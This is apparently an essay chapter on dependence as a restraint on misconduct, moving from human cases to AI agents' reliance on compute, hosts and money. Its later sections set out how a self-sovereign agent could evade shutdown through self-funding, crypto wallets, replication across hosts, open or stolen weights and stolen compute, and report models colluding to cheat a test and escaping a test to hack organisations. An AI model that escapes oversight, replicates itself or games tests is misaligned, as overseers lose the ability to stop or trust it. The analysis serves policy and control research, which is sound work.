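A forager depends on perhaps thirty people and knows all of them. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes a society in which people depend on many strangers. Smith estimated that one untrained workman could hardly make twenty pins in a day, while ten men who divided the work made about 48,000. With that much specialisation, even a labourer's coat requires the work of shepherds, dyers, weavers, sailors and many others, most of whom will never meet the labourer. People in such a society need help from far more people than they have time to befriend in their lives.

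Smith thought that frequent dealing made people honest. In his lectures on jurisprudence, delivered in Glasgow in the 1760s, he called the Dutch the most commercial people in Europe and the most faithful to their word. He argued that a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain from any one swindle. People who seldom deal with each other are more inclined to cheat, because they can gain more from a clever trick than they lose from the damage to their reputation. This is the deterrence condition in words, with the number of future deals standing for the value of the relationship.

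The sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), was less confident in self-interest. He agreed that specialisation binds people together. In his account, simple societies hold together because their members are alike, and complex ones because their members need each other's work. But he argued that two parties whose interests coincide today may be enemies tomorrow, and that a contract holds only because society backs it with rules the parties did not write. Where industry grew faster than its rules, he saw bitter conflict between workers and employers, even though they could not do without each other.

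Smith and Durkheim predict different things about people who live by trade. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested something close to this question by running the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). One player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner, and if the partner rejects the split, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru, who do little with people outside the family, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews. Offers were higher in societies where people gained more from working together and where they traded more in markets.

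A second round, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), measured involvement in markets more carefully, as the share of calories a household bought. The researchers added a dictator game, in which the partner has to accept any offer. In populations that bought 20 percentage points more of their calories, people offered roughly two to three percentage points more. People in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish a low offer.

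These people gave more to strangers they would never identify, so they were not acting out of fear of losing a customer. Living among strangers seems to go with norms of treating them fairly, which people follow even when nobody is looking. But the comparison covers only fifteen populations, and markets tend to come with schools, courts and world religions, which may explain some of the difference. Henrich's group found that people who belonged to a world religion also made fairer offers in some of the games.

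*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* notes that the scope for cooperation shrinks as groups get larger unless people punish those who break the norms. Cooperation therefore does not simply grow with trade. People are tempted to leave the punishing to others. A camp can enforce its norms through gossip, but a city has to rely partly on paid officials.

### Cooperation with nothing to lose

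Dependence is not the only thing that restrains people, because many don't take everything they can even in a game that they play once, with a stranger, in private. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) pooled more than 600 experimental treatments and found that players gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average, though over a third gave nothing. Some people also cooperated at the start of Dal Bó and Fréchette's repeated games even when the games were likely to end too soon to make cooperation worthwhile.

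Players may behave well because an experimenter will see the results, so evidence from outside the laboratory counts for more. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. Each wallet contained an email address, and staff contacted the owner for 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those holding about 13 dollars. The deterrence condition would lead us to expect the opposite, since money in the wallet raises the gain from keeping it and hardly changes the chance of trouble.

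Long-standing customs can work similarly. Derung farmers in south-west China divide a jointly grown harvest in the traditional way even when another division would benefit them more, and nobody polices them. *A norm about harvest division* attributes this to a wish to follow tradition. People also spend money to punish cheats in laboratory games, though *Human and nonhuman norms* reports considerable disagreement about whether they do so outside the laboratory. Wiessner found modest evidence that they do, as some Ju/'hoansi took part in punishments at some loss to themselves and with no visible reward.

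Past dependence could still explain why staff returned the wallets. Tomasello's account would support this explanation, and so would Emerson's idea that people adopt the rules of those they need. A person might also carry a habit from repeated dealings into a rare one-off encounter. But these explanations concern the origins of the behavior rather than the incentives the staff faced at the time, which gave them little reason to return the wallets.

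### People whom dependence did not hold

A swindler depends on other people more than most, since victims supply the income, but does not need any particular victim. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a strategy that resembles swindling. They define trust as checking on a partner less often. The honest strategy checks every round until the partner has proved reliable, then only occasionally. The exploitative strategy cooperates until its partner rarely checks, then defects from then on.

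Suppose that each side earns 1 from an honest round, that cheating an unsuspecting partner earns 1.5, and that trust takes five rounds to establish. After that, the partner checks one round in four at random and cuts off a cheat on discovering one. The swindler earns 5 while building trust, then cheats for four rounds on average and earns another 6. A swindler with only one possible partner ends up with 11 in total and would earn more by staying honest for twelve rounds or more. But a swindler who starts on a new victim at once earns 11 every nine rounds, or about 1.22 a round, against 1 for an honest trader. If each newcomer had to wait three rounds before anyone would deal with them, the swindler's average would fall to about 0.92, less than an honest trader earns. References, deposits and probation periods also make starting again less profitable.

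Lone attackers escape this restraint in another way, by needing little from others. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water, needed very little money and got some of that from his family. No employer, landlord or accomplice could have stopped him. His brother eventually recognised the style of his published manifesto and told the FBI.

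Lone attackers are seldom completely isolated. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Gill, Horgan and Deckert, examined 119 people who carried out or planned attacks alone, and found that about 64 per cent had told family or friends what they intended. Often somebody knew but did not believe it, did not want to report a relative or did not know what to do. An attacker who expects to die has a δ close to zero, so the threat of losing family and friends does not deter them. Stopping the attack then depends on whoever sells the materials or hears about the plan.

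Christopher Knight depended on other people's goods for 27 years but had no relationship with the people he took them from. In 1986, aged about 20, he walked into the woods of central Maine, and he lived near a lake called North Pond until a game warden caught him in 2013. He burgled the surrounding cabins and a summer camp about 1,000 times, taking food, batteries, propane, clothes and books. He said that in those years he spoke to one person, a passing hiker, to whom he said "hi". Michael Finkel tells the story in *The Stranger in the Woods* (2017).

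His need was as great as anyone's, since he did not hunt or farm, and a Maine winter without propane would probably have killed him. But almost nothing in the deterrence condition held. The cabin owners could not refuse him, because he never asked. Some of them hung out bags of groceries or left a pen and paper for a shopping list, and he ignored both. He had no job, friend or reputation to lose. He was arrested once in about a thousand burglaries, so p was around 0.001 for each. His need for food did eventually lead to his arrest, because he returned to the same kitchens year after year and the warden put an alarm in one of them.

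Knight's way of life also depended on nearly everyone else living differently. If the cabin owners had lived as he did, their cabins would have held nothing worth stealing. A society can absorb one such person, or perhaps a few hundred, with little effect.

### Dependence on someone cruel

The dependence that keeps people honest can also keep them with someone who hurts them. A spouse with no income, home or friends of their own has a lot to lose by leaving, and Emerson's theory implies that the other spouse can get away with more mistreatment.

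*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compares American states that began at different times to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. After the change, domestic violence fell by about 30 per cent and suicide among women by between 8 and 16 per cent. A woman's ability to leave also depends on the income she would have outside the marriage. *The Gender Wage Gap and Domestic Violence* (Aizer, 2010) attributes about 9 per cent of the fall in violence against women between 1990 and 2003 to the narrowing gap between women's and men's pay. Such comparisons only partly remove the other differences between states, but both results are what one would expect if better alternatives make a threat to leave believable. That threat can reduce violence even in marriages that last, because the violent partner risks losing the marriage.

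Dependence should not be as strong as possible, because a low value of s traps victims as well as deterring cheats. Dependence protects a victim only where the stronger party also needs something from the victim, as rulers need soldiers and officials.

### How people score on the deterrence condition

The value of relationships, v, is usually very high for people because they need food, warmth and sleep every day, can store little of what they need, and fall ill without warning. One person often meets several of these needs. Someone who betrays a spouse may lose a home, a friend, a second income and care during illness.

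Most people also have a high δ because they expect to live for decades with the same body and name, and many have children who will inherit the family's reputation.

The share that can be replaced, s, varies most. Nobody can quickly replace a parent, a long friendship or twenty years' good standing in a trade, but a shopkeeper is easy to replace in a city with thousands of shops. Large societies partly compensate with records that follow people around, such as credit files, professional licences and references from the last landlord. These records make it harder to start again, even for an honest person with a gap in the record.

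The chance of discovery, p, is often low for a single act against a stranger, as Knight's career shows. It is higher for habits, because a person has one face, has to sleep somewhere and cannot be in two places at once. If each offence carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery, someone who offends every week has only about a 7 per cent chance of going a year undetected. Even if this doesn't deter the offender, it limits how much harm one person does before others refuse to deal with them or lock them up.

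The gain, G, is usually small, because one person can rob only a few houses in a night and larger thefts usually take accomplices. When someone can gain a lot alone, as a trusted cashier or fund manager can, firms rarely rely on the value of the job to keep them honest. They require a second signature, make staff take holidays so that a colleague sees the books, and send in auditors.

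## Compute and the operators who supply it

An AI agent needs compute much as a person needs food. A typical agent runs a language model once for each step it takes, and every run uses chips, memory and electricity. The agent stops when the machine stops. If dependence restrains AI agents at all, the restraint should be clearest in their need for compute.

Compute is only partly comparable to food. A person can eat breakfast and work until evening, but an agent cannot store compute, so a supplier can stop it within seconds. Starvation does lasting damage, whereas an agent whose files are intact can resume a month later from where it stopped. Withholding compute restrains an agent only if stopping is a loss to it, which is uncertain.

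### From weights to accounts

A language-model agent depends on weights, hardware, hosting, and accounts and credentials. Training produces the weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Hardware means the chips that do the arithmetic. Hosting means the building, power, cooling and network connection that keep the chips running. Accounts and credentials, such as passwords and payment details, let the agent rent machines, send email and use websites. The agent needs all four at once, so anyone who controls one of them can stop it unless it can get the same thing elsewhere.

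| Link | Who can cut it if the agent runs on its developer's servers | Who can cut it if the agent runs an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Nobody, once people have downloaded copies |
| Hardware | The developer, or the company that owns the chips | Whoever owns the machine |
| Hosting | The data centre | The data centre, or the person whose house the machine is in |
| Accounts and credentials | The developer, and each service the agent uses | The operator, and each service the agent uses |

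Different companies often control the hardware and the hosting. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes how companies that used to mine bitcoin now lease their buildings and power supply to AI firms, many of which bring their own chips. IREN, a former miner, runs Nvidia chips for Microsoft. If Microsoft rented that capacity to a start-up that ran an agent on it, IREN, Microsoft and the start-up could each switch the agent off.

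IREN could see how much electricity the chips drew and Microsoft could see whose account was paying, but probably only the start-up could read what the agent had written and done. The companies nearest to the machines can refuse service most completely, but they are the least likely to hear of misconduct and would usually have to wait for a complaint, a court order or a tip.

### Closed and open models

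Suppose an AI company runs its agent on servers it controls, holds the only copies of the weights, pays for the chips and issues every password. The agent has nowhere else to go, so s, the share of the relationship it could replace, is close to zero. The company can also retrain the agent, take away its tools or run it more slowly, whereas an employer can dismiss a worker but can't change the worker's habits overnight.

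The other agent runs an open model, whose weights anybody can download and the developer cannot recall. If the operator owns the machine, the operator alone decides whether the agent runs. This agent may depend on its operator as completely as the first one does, but the operator cannot lose the model by behaving badly. A dishonest operator and a dishonest agent can therefore continue working together until an outsider stops them.

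Many agents fall between these two. A customer writes a program that determines which prompts to send to a closed model, which runs on the developer's servers. The customer can stop the program, and the developer can cut off its access to the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models did about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same lag holds for the skills an agent needs to keep itself running, developers have perhaps half a year after a closed model acquires those skills before anyone can download an open model that has them. The cybersecurity results are only a rough guide to the lag for those skills.

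The US government briefly planned to control exports of some model weights as well as chips. It created an export classification for those weights in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Noticing misconduct

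An operator could watch an agent far more closely than any employer watches a worker. It can record every command and file, and often the model's written reasoning. With good monitoring, p, the chance that misconduct leads to a cut-off, could be close to one.

In practice it has been much lower. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that some of its models had begun colluding to cheat on a test, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier, and METR's president discussed one of them before senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*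 (2026).

An agent that gets out of a test is still using its developer's compute, unless it has copied itself somewhere else. OpenAI could have ended its models' run at any time in those weeks, but it had no reason to until somebody noticed, so its control of the compute did not restrain them before then. Delay also matters more than it would with a person, because an agent that works fast, day and night, can do a great deal of harm in three weeks, or help many copies do so.

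### Four levels of independence

An operator's refusal matters less the more an agent can do without the operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent might come to run without one. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, and that plans and acts without continuing human participation. Such an agent has four properties: it works without real-time oversight, covers its own costs, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change.

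They treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide the way there into four levels. Each level removes one kind of dependence.

| Level | What the agent can now do | Dependence that disappears | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use tools and carry out long tasks under supervision | None | The operator, by ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn at least as much as it costs to run, and spend the money itself | On a sponsor's money | The host, or whoever can close the account it runs under |
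| 3. Replicating | Start copies of itself on other machines, without help | On any single host | Hosts that together close copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Self-adapting | Test and install changes to its own tools, strategies and code | On people who repair and update it | Hosts acting widely and quickly enough, or a loss of income that it can't adapt to |

A level 1 agent depends on its sponsor much as a live-in worker depends on an employer for room and board. A level 2 agent pays for its own compute, so its sponsor can no longer stop it by cutting its budget. But a single compute provider can still cut it off, however much money it has saved. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point.

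The large drop in deterrence comes at level 3. In the earlier illustration, the relationship's future was worth 190. If the supplier catches and cuts off a defector half the time, the threat deters any gain up to 95 when the agent can replace nothing. It deters gains only up to 4.75 when copies elsewhere would replace 95 per cent of what one host provides. These figures rest on the large assumption that the agent values its future and counts a copy's survival as its own.

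Level 4 removes a slower kind of dependence, on others for maintenance. Websites change their rules, software stops working and sources of income disappear, so an agent that nobody maintains would probably fail within months unless it could repair itself. Qu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent watches its own performance, proposes a change, tests it, installs it and reverses it if results get worse. They concede that doing this reliably is still an unsolved problem, because attempts at self-improvement can break things that used to work.

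The levels do not account for who supplies the model, which may be the most important dependence for agents built on closed models. An agent can copy its instructions, memory and passwords to a hundred machines, but if every copy relies on the same company to run its model, that company can stop them all at once. To be as hard to stop as level 3 implies, an agent needs an open model, a stolen one, or several companies willing to serve it.

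Qu and colleagues argue that developers might profit from building such an agent. An agent that runs on one platform can lose its income overnight if the platform suspends its account, so an agent that can move is a safer investment. Others might release one as an experiment, with no wish to control it afterwards. But a developer who can't stop the agent also can't keep it from running up losses or breaking the law in ways that can be traced back to them. Developers seeking profit will therefore probably prefer agents that can change hosts but stay under their owners' control.

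### When copies outrun shutdowns

A level 3 agent lasts, in the account Qu and colleagues give, when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut copies down. Epidemiologists reason about infections in the same way: a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person before recovering.

Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average, and hosts shut each copy down after 20 days on average. A copy then starts two others in its lifetime, and the number of copies doubles about every two weeks. Ten copies would become about 900 in three months, if they could pay for the machines. If hosts cut the average lifetime to eight days, each copy would start fewer than one other on average, and the copies would die out. Hosts can therefore stop the growth without catching every copy, as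 long as they shut copies down, on average, before those copies have replaced themselves.

The condition concerns averages, so a line can still die out by chance early on. If copies start and stop at random at the rates above, a line that begins with one copy dies out half the time, because hosts may happen to close the first few copies early. A line that begins with ten copies dies out about one time in a thousand. A line is therefore far easier to end in its first week, when it has few copies, than in its third month.

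The condition also treats each shutdown as a separate event, but real copies may share a model, a pool of money, a payment method or a flaw. Anyone who cuts off or exploits what they share can shut them all down at once. A hundred copies spread over 20 unrelated hosts are much harder to shut down than a thousand in one company's data centres, even if the larger group was growing faster.

Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer, but argue that such control affects "prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread itself across providers and countries. They may well be right. Dependence never prevented every human theft either, but a society can absorb one thief like Christopher Knight. Rarity is less reassuring with agents, because an agent that meets the persistence condition will not stay rare. Qu and colleagues make a related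 point about malicious software, noting that programs that began as curiosities had lasting effects.

### How close agents are

AISI's RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately, including obtaining compute, copying a model's weights and staying on the new machine. AISI found that the best models were consistently good at obtaining compute but struggled to copy themselves onto it and remain there. The institute cautions that a model might pass every part and still fail to replicate itself, so the tests are better at ruling the ability out than at establishing it.

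More recent tests show that AI systems are quickly getting better at self-replication, though the tasks were simplified. These results come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, as summarised in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that companies use internally, which are often more advanced than those on sale. It defined a rogue deployment as a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

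An agent that can start a copy but not protect it meets the first half of level 3. Its λ_spawn is above zero, but its λ_takedown is still high because ordinary security finds the copies. Companies could withdraw from METR's exercise without public notice and redact whatever they liked, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims it could not firmly defend. The published account is therefore more likely to be too mild than too harsh. It is also old by the field's standards, since METR finished collecting evidence in mid-March.

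### When the operator needs the agent

An agent depends on its operator, but an operator that has handed over its customer service, bookkeeping or programming to the agent also depends on it, which makes the agent harder to switch off. In Emerson's theory, this dependence would count as power for the agent, even if the agent threatens no one and doesn't know it has that power.

Suppose a firm would lose 10,000 a day without its agent and would need 20 days to replace it, so switching it off would cost 200,000. The firm finds signs of misconduct and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they are real. If they are, it expects to lose 500,000 by doing nothing. The expected loss from waiting is 150,000, which is less than the cost of switching the agent off, so the firm leaves it running. If it had a tested replacement that could take over in ten days, switching off would cost only 100,000,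 and the firm would act on the same evidence.

This calculation includes only harm to the firm. If the agent is cheating the firm's suppliers, the firm may even gain from it. Liability of the sort Aguirre proposes would make the firm count the suppliers' losses as its own, and so make it more willing to refuse.

An operator usually loses little by stopping one copy, because it can start another. It loses much more when the fault is in the model, because every copy shares it. An employer can dismiss one bad clerk and keep the rest, but a firm that stops trusting a model has to replace every copy at once, and so does every other firm that uses it. Wu illustrates the effect of such a sudden loss with the failure of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, which took down the trading firms Coinbase and Robinhood and several others within minutes. European regulators have since named 19 technology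 companies whose failure could damage the financial system, and it is still an open question whether they should add suppliers of AI models to the list.

The nearest thing to a real test came on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived in the afternoon and the models were offline that evening, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Because the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign.

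The company complied and objected immediately. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, which this order had not followed. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that the company also considered the order disproportionate. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was widely available again on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations the government had approved.

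A government was therefore able to cut off everybody's access to two of the world's most capable models within hours and keep it off for nearly three weeks. This is evidence against the idea that nobody would dare to switch AI off. But it was an easy case, because few customers could have built much around either model. Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days, and access to Mythos 5 had always been tightly restricted. The order also did not affect older models. Nobody has yet withdrawn a model that thousands of firms had relied on for a year. It is unclear whether customers' losses contributed to the reversal.

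The removal was also not a response to misconduct by an agent. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which people could have used to find weaknesses in software. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and earns money from hosting the models, yet its findings led to their removal. At least one supplier, then, did examine the models and report what it found.

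A model is easiest to withhold before anyone depends on it, because a month's delay disappoints customers, while withdrawing the model after a year may stop their businesses. In the same weeks OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the government had approved. An executive order that President Trump signed at the start of June had set up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though it described participation as voluntary.

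### Customer checks by cloud providers

An agent that has left its operator has to rent machines from someone. Cloud companies that know who their customers are can more easily trace an act to whoever did it and keep out a customer who comes back under another name. Banks have long had to identify their customers, a requirement known as "know your customer".

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreigners who open or hold accounts. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duty, and the department would have gained powers to restrict access for people who use the cloud for cyberattacks, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule has never taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule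 (Department of Commerce)*, and the department does not appear to have finished it since.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed identity checks on cloud customers, arguing that they are costly, especially for small firms, and do little to reduce abuse at scale. It wanted the government to encourage better methods of detecting abuse instead. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to pay for the checks, but its objection has some force, since a host can learn from a passport who opened an account but not what the account is running. Identification is still useful once detection has found misconduct, because it keeps a customer the host has refused from returning under another account.

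Identity checks might work better against agents than against criminals, who can buy false papers. *RepliBench* found that the models of 2025 could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass such checks, though newer models may do better. An agent still has no passport of its own, so it must forge one or find a person willing to lend a name, and that person can refuse, demand payment or go to the police. The 2024 proposal would have required checks only on foreign customers, so an agent using an American's account would have passed unexamined.

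Two later measures have a narrower aim. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A new BIS rule has also restricted the remote rental of American chips since 19 November. Until then, US export controls did not stop data centres from renting out computing power to customers in countries that needed a licence to buy the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had held since 2009 that selling cloud computing was not an export.

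The new rule requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is in force, and the government is collecting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

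BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close a way around the existing limits on chip sales. It will push data centres to find out where their largest customers have their headquarters. The rule does not address a customer that rents eight chips, and it treats an account the same whether a person or a program controls it. Qu and colleagues come closer to the problem by suggesting that hosts look for unusual patterns in how accounts rent machines. For example, if an account opens 40 others in an afternoon, the host should telephone the customer, whatever the customer's nationality.

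### Other hosts and theft

If every American cloud company checked its customers and refused any agent known to have cheated, the agent could still look elsewhere, and it would need only one willing host. If 100 hosts could run it and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about 0.6 per cent. Separate refusals therefore do little to keep the agent from finding a host unless hosts share what they know, as people in a Ju/'hoansi camp do by talking about everyone, or unless few hosts are able to run it.

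The number of operators may be smaller than it appears. Some networks let owners of spare chips rent them out directly, usually for cryptocurrency, with no single company in charge. Wu examined io.net, which lists 327,000 devices. Only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day, and the 327,000 includes fake devices that people registered in 2024. These networks also depend on subsidies. The busiest part of another network, Bittensor, pays its suppliers 20 to 40 times as much in newly issued tokens as it earns from customers. If the subsidies end before customer revenue can replace them, many of these hosts will leave.

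Such networks could not support millions of agents, but they could support a few thousand copies of one, which is enough to start meeting the persistence condition. Most of the machines are in rich countries, where courts and police can reach their owners. But Wu finds that nobody has settled who should be responsible for an agent that an anonymous developer has released onto such a network. Without a responsible party, courts and police have to act against each machine's owner in turn.

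An agent that steals what it runs on does not need the supplier's consent. Criminals have for years run programs on other people's computers without permission, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, and an agent could do the same. The owner would have no more chance to refuse than Knight's victims had. An agent could also steal the weights of a closed model, or have a person steal them. The developer would then permanently lose control over the first link in the chain, because it could not take back a copy. So a company's hold over its own agents depends as much on its security as on its contracts.

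Stealing compute is harder than stealing food, because the larger models need servers full of expensive chips and can't run on a hijacked laptop or doorbell camera. Those chips are mostly in data centres, whose owners rent them out by the hour and notice unpaid use. An agent that lived by theft would have to keep returning to the few places that have them, the same habit that led to Knight's arrest.

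## Money: earning, holding and spending

An agent that does not steal its compute has to pay for it or have someone else pay. People have to pay for food and rent too, and money restrains them both when they earn it and when they hold it. Most adults live on wages, and an employer who catches an employee stealing can stop the wages the same day. Shapiro and Stiglitz's model implies that this threat works only if the job is better than what the employee could quickly find elsewhere. Banks also restrain people, because they check who their customers are, record every payment and can close an account. Someone without an account will have trouble drawing a salary or renting a flat.

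Savings make people less dependent on an employer. A person with $10,000 in the bank might live on it for four months. An agent cannot store compute, but it can save money to buy it later. If an agent cost a dollar an hour to run, roughly what Qu and colleagues report for one cheap recent model, $10,000 could keep it running for nearly 14 months.

### Accounts and keys

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) points out that a program cannot simply become a customer of an ordinary financial firm, because the firm has to identify the customer, screen for money laundering and settle who is liable if something goes wrong. So in practice, any bank account or card that an agent uses belongs to a person or a company.

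A cryptocurrency wallet has no such requirement. It relies on a private key, a secret number used to sign payments from a matching address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A program can generate a key in a fraction of a second, and nobody asks whose it is. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for a self-sovereign agent and note that some companies already sell language-model use and cloud machines for cryptocurrency. An agent could therefore collect its income, keep it and spend it on compute without a bank.

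### The break-even condition

To do without a sponsor, the agent also has to earn enough. Qu and colleagues express the requirement as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are inference (running the language model), outside tools and data, rented machines and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition and controls its own money has reached the second of their four levels. One profitable kind of work, or a few good months, can be enough.

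The best evidence on what agents could earn is the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed with the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a combined price of $144,000. That is an average of about $600 and 25 hours per project. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

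Qu and colleagues cite a best score of 2.5 per cent, from the launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates that update to July 2026 and gives the score as 16.1 per cent.

### A budget for one project

A score of 15.8 per cent can be turned into a rough budget. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. For payment fees, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone could reproduce 137 million small blockchain payments for about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The costs of tools and machines in the table are assumptions.

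| Item | Dollars per project attempted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | 95 | 15.8 per cent of $600 |
| Inference | up to 150 | The Center's limit for Fable 5 |
| Tools and data | 5 | Assumed: 100 purchases at five cents |
| Cloud | 24 | Assumed: one day at a dollar an hour |
| Transactions | 0.26 | 100 payments at a quarter of a cent |
| Retries | 0 | The limit already covers revisions |
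| Balance | about −84 | |

The $150 is a ceiling, and the Center set it high enough that most projects finish below it, so the actual loss is smaller. If inference averaged $65, the agent would break even. At the full $150, it would need to succeed on about 30 per cent of projects to break even, nearly twice the July score. Since the best score rose sixfold between October and July, agents may reach that rate soon.

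The budget overstates the agent's income by assuming that a client is waiting for every project and will pay the full price a human would charge. But a real agent could turn down work it is bad at. It would have to learn from experience which projects to refuse, because the Center found that the time a project takes a professional hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed.

Clients also have to check what they receive. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client who opened the model would have noticed and refused to pay. The Center also tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. This was partly because AI systems are still poor at operating the professional software.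 Clients who leave the checking to AI are therefore less likely to catch this kind of cheating.

Programming looks far more profitable. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave the later model Fable 5.1 a set of 21 web-programming tasks and ran it 63 times. It succeeded 58 times for a total of $75, or about $1.30 per success. Even $10 per task would cover that cost several times over, but the client or any competitor could run the same model for the same $1.30. Competition should therefore shrink the margin most in the work that models do most reliably.

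Trials of agents running a whole business are fewer and older. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money because the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let staff talk it into discounts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that, according to its builder, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running costs of a dollar an hour would have taken $168 of that. They also cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which made a fortune on paper. Most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies. Newer models would probably do better than any of these.

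### Why a thin margin restrains little

An agent can meet the break-even condition and still have little to lose. Suppose it keeps $5 a day after costs, and δ is 0.95 per day. Its future income is then worth 0.95 × 5/0.05 = $95. Losing that income would not deter it from stealing $100, even if it were certain to be caught and could find no other work. It would have more to lose if it also cared about continuing to run, but it may not.

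Employers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model pay above the going rate so that workers have something to lose if they are fired. A customer has little reason to pay an agent extra when identical copies would do the job for less. An agent about to run out of money has even less to lose, because it has no future honest work to protect unless something changes. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may drift into spam, phishing or other illegal work if that pays better, even if its developer built it for something harmless.

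One remedy they discuss does not rely on the margin. The law could give an agent a limited legal status, so that a court could fine it, freeze its funds and require it to post a bond in advance. A $1,000 bond that the agent would lose if caught adds p × 1,000 to the left side of the deterrence condition. If p is 0.5, that is $500, compared with $47.50 from the income in the example. However, a bond deters only an agent that wants its money back. Qu and colleagues add that full legal personhood could shield the people behind the agent, and they would keep those people liable too.

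### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

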